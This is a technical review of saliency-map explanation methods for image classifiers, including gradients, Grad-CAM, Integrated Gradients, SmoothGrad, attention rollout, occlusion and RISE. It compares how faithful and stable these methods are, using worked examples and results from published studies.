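# Faithfulness and stability of saliency explanation methods for image classifiers

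## What do faithfulness and stability mean for a saliency map?

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to one output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. Makers of medical software show these maps beside the classifier's result for a scan, and engineers use them to find out why a model makes mistakes. Both groups need a map to be faithful and stable, and it can be one without the other. A faithful map reflects what the model actually relied on. A stable map hardly changes when someone alters the image slightly and the classifier's decision stays the same.

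### The classifier and the map

A classifier is a function $f$. Its input is an image $x$, represented as a list of numbers (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). Its output is a score for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It matters whether a saliency map explains a score or a probability, because the probability of "cat" can rise just because the score of "dog" fell.

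Running the model once on an image is a forward pass. A backward pass works through the same computation in reverse and yields the gradient: for each input number, the rate at which the class score would change if that number moved by a tiny amount. One backward pass delivers all 150,528 rates together. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these rates directly into a map. They started from a linear model, where the score is $w \cdot x + b$ and the size of each weight in $w$ plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image $x_0$ it nearly is:

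$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad g = \nabla f_c(x_0).$$

So they used the gradient $g$ as the weights and took, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. This linear approximation is only reliable very close to the input image.

Two designs dominate image classification, and each provides different internal values for building a saliency map. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the grids from earlier layers, and the grids become smaller. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last grid measures 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 14 rows of 14, and turns each patch into a list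 of numbers called a token. In every layer, the network uses attention to update each token with information from the others, mixing their contents according to computed weights that add up to one. In the original design, an extra token that belongs to no patch collects information from the rest and is used to compute the class scores.

A saliency map is then a function $M(f, x, c)$ of the model, the image and the class. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". Some methods cannot do this. Maps that consist only of attention weights, for example, don't depend on the class, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out. The phrase "how much it mattered" also leaves open what the comparison is, and a pixel has no natural "off" state to compare against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong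 and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of this family makes its own assumption about the comparison, whether or not the user knows about it.

### Faithful, plausible, or on the object

Poolpol and colleagues say a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the model's output and no other region. A map can therefore fail by missing an influential region or by marking one with little influence. Faithfulness is judged against the trained model, including its faults, so a faithful map of a bad model shows the bad grounds for its decisions. Their own classifier, which sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, got only 57% of the test cases right, but they could still compare how faithful different maps were to it.

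Suppose a classifier has learnt to recognise ships by the water around them. A faithful saliency map would mark the water, even though a map that marked the hull would look more reasonable to a person. How reasonable a map seems to a person is called its plausibility. The usual way to score plausibility, described in *EvalAttAI* (2023), is to count the important pixels that fall inside a human-drawn region around the object, so the unfaithful hull map would score higher here.

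In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They wrote about language models, but the argument also applies to images. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need an explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations does not help either, since an explanation should also cover the model's errors. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model works. They add that an explanation is unlikely to be perfectly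 faithful because it simplifies what it explains, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful a map is, and for which images.

Overlap with the object is also a weak measure because a map can score well on it without using any model. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes as a control a fixed map centred on the frame, which put 50% of its weight on the annotated object. Grad-CAM++, a method that combines feature maps with gradients, put 49% there on ResNet-50, a difference within the margin of error.

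Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, separately measured overlap, faithfulness and the model's reliance on the lesion, using 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer. The peak of the map from Grad-CAM, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM++, fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of cases when the breast had little dense tissue, and in 44% when it had much. Jaheen then replaced pixels in the order in which the maps ranked them. In at least 94% of views, replacing the top-ranked pixels first lowered the class score more than replacing the bottom-ranked ones first. This is a weak test, but many maps that missed the lesion must have passed it. A third test filled in the lesion itself and showed that the classifiers depended less on the lesion in dense breasts. Differences in lesion type account for about half or more of the gap in overlap. Some of the rest may reflect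 the model's lower reliance on the lesion rather than a fault in the maps.

### What has to stay the same

A saliency map is stable if it changes little when the image changes slightly and the classifier's decision stays the same. If the alteration changes the predicted class, there is good reason for the map to change too. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that stability matters in practice because people who have seen the explanation for one input assume that it holds for others that look the same to them. They also distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable model. Either can occur without the other, and a faithful explanation of a function that changes quickly may itself have to change quickly.

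The literature also uses "stability" for several other properties. One is repeatability, which is whether a method that draws random noise or random masks gives the same map when run twice on the same image. Another is low sensitivity to settings. Most methods have settings, such as the amount of noise or the colour that stands for a missing pixel, and a map may depend on them too much.

Stability can also mean that a map changes little when the network is retrained. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared maps from three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning, a later phase of training that adjusts more of the network. It used only images that all three networks classified correctly both times, and measured how much the marked areas overlapped, with 1 being a perfect match. InceptionV3 was more stable than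 DenseNet201 under the saliency method LayerCAM (0.777 against 0.699) but less stable under Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690), so which network appeared more stable depended on the method. The weights had changed between the two maps, so a faithful map should have changed somewhat too, and the overlap score cannot separate that change from noise in the method.

### Two extreme cases

A method that returns the same map for every image and every model is perfectly stable, but its map carries no information about the classifier. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that optimising for stability alone produces a "vacuous constant explanation". Such a map could be a fixed bright spot in the middle of the frame, which would often look sensible because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

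Real methods can come close to this. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace which patches feed the final token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and rollout had the best stability score, 0.090 against 0.186 for the runner-up (lower is better). Its maps were also nearly flat. Their brightest point fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. This overlap score does not establish whether the maps were faithful, but a result so close to chance is only weak evidence in their favor. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about convolutional networks that detect manufacturing defects. A map that follows a defect has to shift when the defect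 is shifted within the image, so a map that stays put may be stable only because it ignores the details behind the prediction.

The opposite extreme is an exact answer that does not last. Take a class score that depends on the brightness $v$ of one pixel, between 0 and 1:

$$h(v) = v + 0.001\,\sin(10000\,v).$$

The score always stays within 0.001 of $v$, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(10000\,v)$, which swings between 11 and −9. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, and at the first three steps the slope is 11, then about 1.5, then about −8.9. Each figure is the correct gradient at its point. Saliency maps built from these gradients would show the pixel as very important, then fairly unimportant, then important in the opposite direction, for three images that look identical.

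Trained networks behave somewhat like this. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added a little random noise to an image and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The two looked identical to a person, and the model classified every image along the path correctly. Yet the derivative for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest value in the gradient. This was one pixel on one path, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. But it fits how such networks work, since many compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, where the slope jumps.

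Whether the exact gradient is faithful depends on the question. It is right about infinitesimal changes to the pixel, but it is useless for predicting what would happen if the pixel went dark, because $h$ is practically equal to $v$ and the useful answer is about 1 everywhere. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one assumption researchers make when they test faithfulness is that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. Under that assumption, the jagged gradient is unfaithful by definition. But the assumption only makes sense if "what the model relied on" refers to something coarser than the slope at a point, and a method that computes slopes is not meant to measure that.

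### Testing during the making of a map, or afterwards

A simple way to test any saliency map is to remove the regions it ranks highest, run the model again, and see whether the class score falls. The test doesn't require knowing how the map was produced. Poolpol and colleagues applied it to seven methods, removing patches in steps of 5%, which takes about twenty forward passes per map.

Some methods remove parts of the image while building the map. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the class score drops. These drops form the map, so each value is a measurement on the model. Yeh and colleagues proved that when a test removes one pixel at a time, the map with the smallest possible error is exactly the one that occlusion produces. A good result on that test is therefore guaranteed and is not independent evidence. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other removals. For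 example, a classifier might give a high score for "face" if it finds at least one eye. Covering either eye alone doesn't change the score, so occlusion correctly measures zero for both, and a reader would wrongly conclude that eyes do not matter. These slower methods provide a claim that someone can state exactly and check, but only within the limits of the removals tried.

The fast methods don't support such a claim about removal. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, both on the unaltered image. It may rank the regions well, but computing it doesn't show whether it does. Checking that takes further computation afterwards. In practice, researchers run the check on a test set and publish an average, so a doctor looking at a single patient's map has only that average to go on.

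Passes through the model are the natural unit for measuring this computation. Occlusion over a 14 by 14 grid of regions needs 197 forward passes, one for the untouched image and one for each region, and methods that use random masks need thousands. Running times show roughly the same pattern but are noisier. Nishankar and colleagues measured times per map from 21 milliseconds to 11 seconds, with occlusion the slowest. In their table, SmoothGrad took less time than a single gradient (20.9 against 31.9 milliseconds), which can hardly reflect the computation involved, because SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

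High stability with low faithfulness is the dangerous combination for people who rely on these maps. Users eventually notice an unstable map because it highlights different places in two nearly identical scans, but a stable map passes every informal check they are likely to try. A radiologist who crops the image a little differently and sees the same lesion highlighted will feel reassured, although the repetition may come from the method alone. Subhash and colleagues report that users do trust robust explanations more. In debugging, a stable but unfaithful map can hide the fault an engineer is trying to find. If the ship classifier's map highlights the hull in every test photograph, nobody will check whether the classifier relies on the water.

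## How do the fast methods compute a map?

The fast methods build a saliency map from the network's gradients, feature maps or attention weights, without covering parts of the image to see how the output changes. The table lists five that appear throughout the literature, with the computation each needs and the finest detail it can show for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Passes for one map | Finest detail | Differs between classes |
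|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | one pixel | yes |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | one feature-map cell (32 by 32 pixels in ResNet-50) | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward, as many backward | one pixel | yes |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 forward, 50 backward | one pixel | yes |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | one patch (16 by 16 pixels in ViT-B/16) | no |

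Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad fall between the fast and slow methods. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps of Integrated Gradients take about as much as 150 forward passes. Occlusion over a 14 by 14 grid takes 197 forward passes. At 300 steps, Integrated Gradients requires more than four times as much computation as that occlusion run.

### The plain gradient

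The simplest map is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour channels. They also interpret a large derivative as meaning that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Nudging one pixel slightly and running the model again can check a single derivative, but this only confirms the arithmetic. Turning the derivatives into a picture involves several more choices. One is whether to take their absolute values, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. For handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative. They also found that a few pixels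 have such extreme values that the rest of the map can look black, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile.

The best-known failure of the plain gradient is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though the output would drop to 0 if $x$ did. A photograph with far more evidence for "zebra" than the classifier needs could have the same problem. Small changes to the stripes would hardly change the score, so the map could be faint where the evidence is strongest.

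### Why pixel gradients look like noise

A gradient map of a photograph usually looks like speckle that is somewhat denser around the object. Much of this comes from the ReLU, the unit in the formula above, which appears in very large numbers in most convolutional networks. A ReLU passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. On the backward pass, it lets the gradient through only where its input was positive.

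The derivative for a pixel is therefore a sum over all routes from that pixel to the class score that pass only through open units. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it. The enormous number of positive and negative products largely cancel, leaving a small remainder. A neighbouring pixel meets each filter at a different position, so its products and their sum are different. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small group of neighbours. During the backward pass, such a layer sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and nothing to the others, which adds to the speckle.

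A slight change to the image turns some units on and others off. The gradient jumps when a unit switches and stays constant between switches, and a deeper network has more switches. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, summarises earlier research showing that correlations between gradients in deep ReLU networks decay exponentially with depth until the gradients resemble white noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. The speckle may therefore correctly describe the network at that exact image rather than being an error in the method.

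Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. For two nearby images $x$ and $x'$, the gradients $g$ satisfy

$$\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

Here $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function, or how quickly its slope changes. A smooth activation with low curvature keeps the gradient steady. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so its curvature has no finite limit there and the bound provides no guarantee.

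Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass to reduce noise in the map. The resulting maps are sharp, but they look nearly the same whether the class being explained is "cat" or "dog".

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids most of the noise by stopping the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score for each of their cells. The average gradient over the $Z$ cells of a feature map becomes its weight. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

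$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the backward pass gives these gradients:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\; G^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}; \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\; G^2 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.1\\-0.3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

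The averages of $G^1$ and $G^2$ are 0.5 and −0.2, and these are the weights. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\-0.2&1.0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dropping the negatives means a reader cannot tell a cell that counted against the class from one that had no effect. The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which places each value at the centre of its cell and blends gradually between the centres. In this example, the pixels in the middle of the image get 0.375, the average of all four cells, even though no cell had that value.

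The enlargement smooths the map. In ResNet-50 the grid is 7 by 7, so 49 numbers determine the values of 50,176 pixels. The cell centres are 32 pixels apart, and the map changes linearly between them. If its peak is 1, adjacent pixels can differ by at most 1/32, or about 3%. The map therefore cannot show detail finer than the grid. If the classifier relied on a scratch one pixel wide, the scratch could appear only as a blurred patch dozens of pixels across.

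Another reason Grad-CAM avoids the speckle on ResNet-50 is that the backward pass to the last feature maps crosses no ReLU. After those maps, the network only averages each one over its cells and feeds the averages into a linear layer. The weights are therefore the same for every image, and only the feature maps differ. This makes the Grad-CAM map smooth across the picture, but its 49 numbers can still change between nearly identical images, and Kowsar and colleagues found Grad-CAM less stable than the plain gradient on this network.

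This design also gives Grad-CAM a sum rule, which it does not have in general. On a network that averages and then applies a linear layer, the cells add up to the class score minus a constant before Grad-CAM drops the negative values. In the example above, the cells add up to 0.7 before that step and 1.5 after it, so the finished map no longer adds up to the score minus the constant.

On other networks, such as VGG-16, the gradients differ between the cells of one feature map, and averaging them can distort the result. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. In the worked example this gives

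$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\-0.3&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left and bottom right cells have equal values here, whereas Grad-CAM gave the bottom right cell twice the value. The top right cell, which Grad-CAM set to zero, counts in favour of the class. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known failure of Grad-CAM and say that HiResCAM has a valid sum rule at the layer level.

Even a correct value for a cell may end up over the wrong pixels when the grid is enlarged, because enlarging it assumes that each cell responds mainly to the part of the image beneath it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested this assumption by altering an image in small steps to push all the values in one cell towards zero, then checking which pixels had changed. Some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a small part, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face recognition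 networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. These results are a direct objection to reading an enlarged map pixel by pixel, but they come from example pictures, so they don't establish how often such a reading misleads people.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion on 2,510 images. Its rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

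A coarse map can be enough to show that a classifier relies on the wrong parts of an image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

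When software scales each map to its own maximum, the map no longer shows how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "tiger cat" was below $10^{-16}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They regarded this as robustness, but someone who saw only the map could not tell that the network had given "tiger cat" almost no probability.

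### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the image $x$ and average the gradient along the way. The value for input $i$ is that average times the distance the input has travelled:

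$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

In the saturation example, the input moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the rise in the output, whereas the plain gradient gave zero.

The match is no accident. Write $g(t) = f_c(x' + t(x - x'))$ for the class score along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative, so integrating from 0 to 1 gives

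$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = g(1) - g(0) = f_c(x) - f_c(x').$$

The values in the map must add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over equal steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is too far off.

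This check takes very little computation and catches errors. The jagged one-pixel score from earlier, $h(v) = v + 0.001\sin(10000\,v)$, rises by 1.00 when the pixel goes from black to white. Integrated Gradients gives 0.86 with 50 equal steps, which fails the check, and 0.96 with 300 steps, which is within the tolerance.

### What the sum check leaves open

The check compares only the sum of the map's values with the required total, so a map can pass even if the total is not distributed correctly among its tens of thousands of values. For example, a bright spot in the middle of the frame would pass if someone scaled it to the right total.

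Even serious methods can give contradictory attributions that each add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so $x_1$ gets all the credit and the attribution is $(1, 0)$. If $x_1$ rises first and $x_2$ afterwards, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets all the credit and the attribution is $(0, 1)$. A method based on Shapley values from game theory averages over both orders and gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

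The same holds for any route from baseline to image, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes in proposing a different route. The total of the scores depends only on the route's two ends, but how that total is divided among the inputs depends on the route between them. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable inputs alike. This is a reasonable requirement, but meeting it does not make the result right for every question. In the example above, a reader who saw a score of 0 for $x_2$ would expect that setting it to zero would change nothing, but doing so would bring the output down to zero.

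The map also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each input gets half of the attribution. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the second input gets all of it because the first input doesn't change. The model is the same in both cases, and each map is correct for its baseline.

In images, this creates a blind spot. A pixel that equals its baseline gets a value of zero, whatever the gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels can therefore never appear in the map (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, 2020). Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which a classifier could recognise even though the map would never highlight it. Common alternative baselines are random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or an average over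 many training images, but each of these moves the blind spot or spreads it out. A user may not know which baseline is in use. Many networks expect images with the average colour already subtracted, and for these a baseline of zeros is grey.

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ also copies part of the photograph into the map. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the image can produce one in the map even if the gradients have none, which makes the map more plausible without making it more faithful.

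Saturation can still cause a problem with a black baseline, where the images along the line are darkened copies of the photograph. If the class score is already close to its final value at a quarter of full brightness, nearly all of the total comes from very dark images. The training data may have included few such images, and the network's gradients on them may have little to do with how it classifies the original photograph.

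### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad attacks the noise directly. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute a gradient map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the results:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Simonyan and colleagues had similarly averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored copies of an image in 2013. For SmoothGrad, a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no correct map for comparison. The case that SmoothGrad is more faithful rests on their conjecture that the gradient's rapid fluctuations are meaningless and only its local average matters.

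The conjecture is right for the jagged score $h$, because averaging over the noise cancels the swings and leaves the useful slope of 1. But the individual slopes scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of only 50 samples is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself. A second run with fresh noise could give 0 or 2. Real networks may be much less jagged than $h$, but a map that appears to have converged may still be inaccurate at some pixels.

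The result also depends on whether the software takes absolute values before or after averaging. If it takes them before, the swings cannot cancel, and the result for $h$ is about 6.4 rather than 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is not the gradient of any smoothed model, while averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

At a level of 15%, SmoothGrad's noise has a standard deviation of about 38 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, which makes the image visibly grainy. SmoothGrad therefore describes the model's behaviour over a much wider neighbourhood than the images that look identical to the original. Some of the samples aren't valid images, because noise pushes a fully black pixel below zero about half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such out-of-range samples add noise to nearly every SmoothGrad map, and puts that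 noise's share as high as 12.6%.

SmoothGrad has no sum rule, and it does not fix saturation if the class score is flat throughout the neighbourhood. One remedy is to apply the noise to Integrated Gradients instead, but each noisy copy then needs its own set of integration steps. Kowsar and colleagues report 50 steps for each of 25 noisy copies in their main text, which makes 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes per map. Their supplement reports 25 steps for each of 5 copies, which makes 125 of each.

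### Attention rollout

Attention rollout needs no gradients. Each layer's attention weights form a table with one row per token. A later layer's table is hard to interpret on its own because each token already contains a mixture of many patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed tracing this mixture back to the input by multiplying the tables of all the layers.

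Each layer usually runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, and rollout averages them into one table $W_\ell$. A layer also adds its result to the token it started from, so part of each token passes through unchanged. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by giving half the weight to the token itself:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

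Suppose the class token, the extra token used to compute the class scores, gives 40% of its attention in the last layer to patch P, and patch P gave 30% of its attention in the previous layer to patch Q. After halving, the route from Q through P to the class token has a weight of $0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$. Matrix multiplication adds up the weights of all such routes. The class token's row of $R$ has one value for each patch, and these values form the map.

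Each row of $R$ sums to 1, whatever the class score. The calculation does not use the class, so the map is the same for every class and cannot show whether a patch raised or lowered the score.

The attention tables also cover only part of what a transformer computes. They record how much of a token moves, but not what it contains or what the rest of each layer does with it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of transformers that predict numbers rather than classes, therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal values change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* argues for rollout on the grounds that the tables are part of the network's own machinery for routing information, so reading them is more direct than working backwards with gradients. That argument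 concerns how information is routed, though, and has little bearing on how the network reaches its decision.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They took a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, replaced one word of its input at a time, and measured the effect on the output. In the last layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews, they compared rollout with gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13. They cautioned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

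The repeated multiplication also helps explain why rollout maps of images can be nearly flat. Multiplying by each table takes weighted averages of rows, and repeated averaging makes the rows more alike. After twelve layers, the class token's row may differ little from any other token's. The map then has little contrast unless tokens across the whole image attend to the same few patches.

### Adapting the methods to current vision transformers

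The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad work unchanged on transformers because they only need the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Kowsar and colleagues ran them on ViT-Base and on the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used the same settings as on ResNet-50, with 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and 25 samples with 15% noise for SmoothGrad.

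Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out on a grid, so to use it on a transformer, users arrange the list of patch tokens by their positions in the image. In ViT-B/16, each token consists of 768 numbers, so this yields 768 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. If the network computes its scores from the class token alone, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the scores, so their gradients are exactly zero and the map is blank. Users then have to take the tokens from before the last attention step.

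Rollout cannot be applied directly to every transformer, and its map does not depend on the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applied it to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny, which computes attention within small windows and merges patches between stages, so its attention tables cannot simply be multiplied together. *GMAR* (2025) makes the map depend on the class by using gradients to weight the attention heads instead of averaging them equally. This follows a suggestion Abnar and Zuidema made in 2020 and adds a backward pass.

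Guided backpropagation can fail unnoticed. Kowsar and colleagues report that its deletion and insertion scores, two measures of faithfulness, match those of the plain gradient to three decimals on both ViT-Base and CLIP. This is probably because guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and these transformers use a smooth activation function instead, so the method returns the plain gradient.

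## How do the slower methods test the model as they go?

The slower methods build a saliency map by running the classifier on altered copies of the image. Nearly all of them share one set-up. They divide the image $x$ into $n$ regions, keep a set $S$ of them, and fill the others with a replacement such as grey or blur. Write $x_S$ for the altered image and

$$v(S) = f_c(x_S)$$

for its class score. If $S$ contains every region, this is the score of the original image. If $S$ is empty, it is the score of the replacement alone. With 50 regions there are $2^{50}$ possible sets, about a million billion, so no method can try them all. The methods differ in which sets they try and in how they turn the resulting scores into a map.

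The differences are easier to see with two imaginary classifiers. The either-eye classifier from earlier gives "face" a score of 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. A both-eyes classifier gives it 1 if both eyes are visible and 0 otherwise.

### Occlusion

With $U$ for the set of all regions, the drop that occlusion records for region $i$ is

$$M_i = v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability dropped most when the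 square covered a wheel. That feature map alone would have given the wrong idea of what the classification depended on.

The squares can overlap, which gives a smoother map but takes more runs of the model. A square of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction on a 224 by 224 image, so the model has to classify 441 altered images plus the original.

Anyone can check an occlusion map by covering the same region again, which should give the same drop in score because the method uses no random sampling. But the map only measures the effect of removing one region at a time. With the either-eye classifier, each eye gets 0 because the other eye is enough to keep the score up. With the both-eyes classifier, each eye gets 1, so the drops add up to 2 even though the score can't fall by more than 1. Each drop also includes the effect of adding a grey square to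 the picture.

### RISE

RISE hides many parts of the image at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to a smooth mask slightly bigger than the image, crop it at a random offset, and multiply the image by it, so the hidden parts fade to black. After $N$ masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the value for pixel $\lambda$ is the average of the masks at that pixel, weighted by the class scores:

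$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,p}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot m_k)\, m_k(\lambda).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a cell is on, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The grid is coarse because switching single pixels can change the score erratically, and because a coarse grid has far fewer possible masks to sample from.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the smooth edges of the masks, $R(\lambda)$ estimates the mean class score over all masks that leave pixel $\lambda$ visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the overall mean score rather than zero. For the either-eye classifier, each eye gets 1 and everything else gets 0.75. RISE finds the eyes that occlusion missed, because half of the masks that hide one eye also hide the other.

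Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. RISE needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any architecture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore uses it as a control. If a method that uses a network's internals is no more faithful than RISE, using them has brought no benefit.

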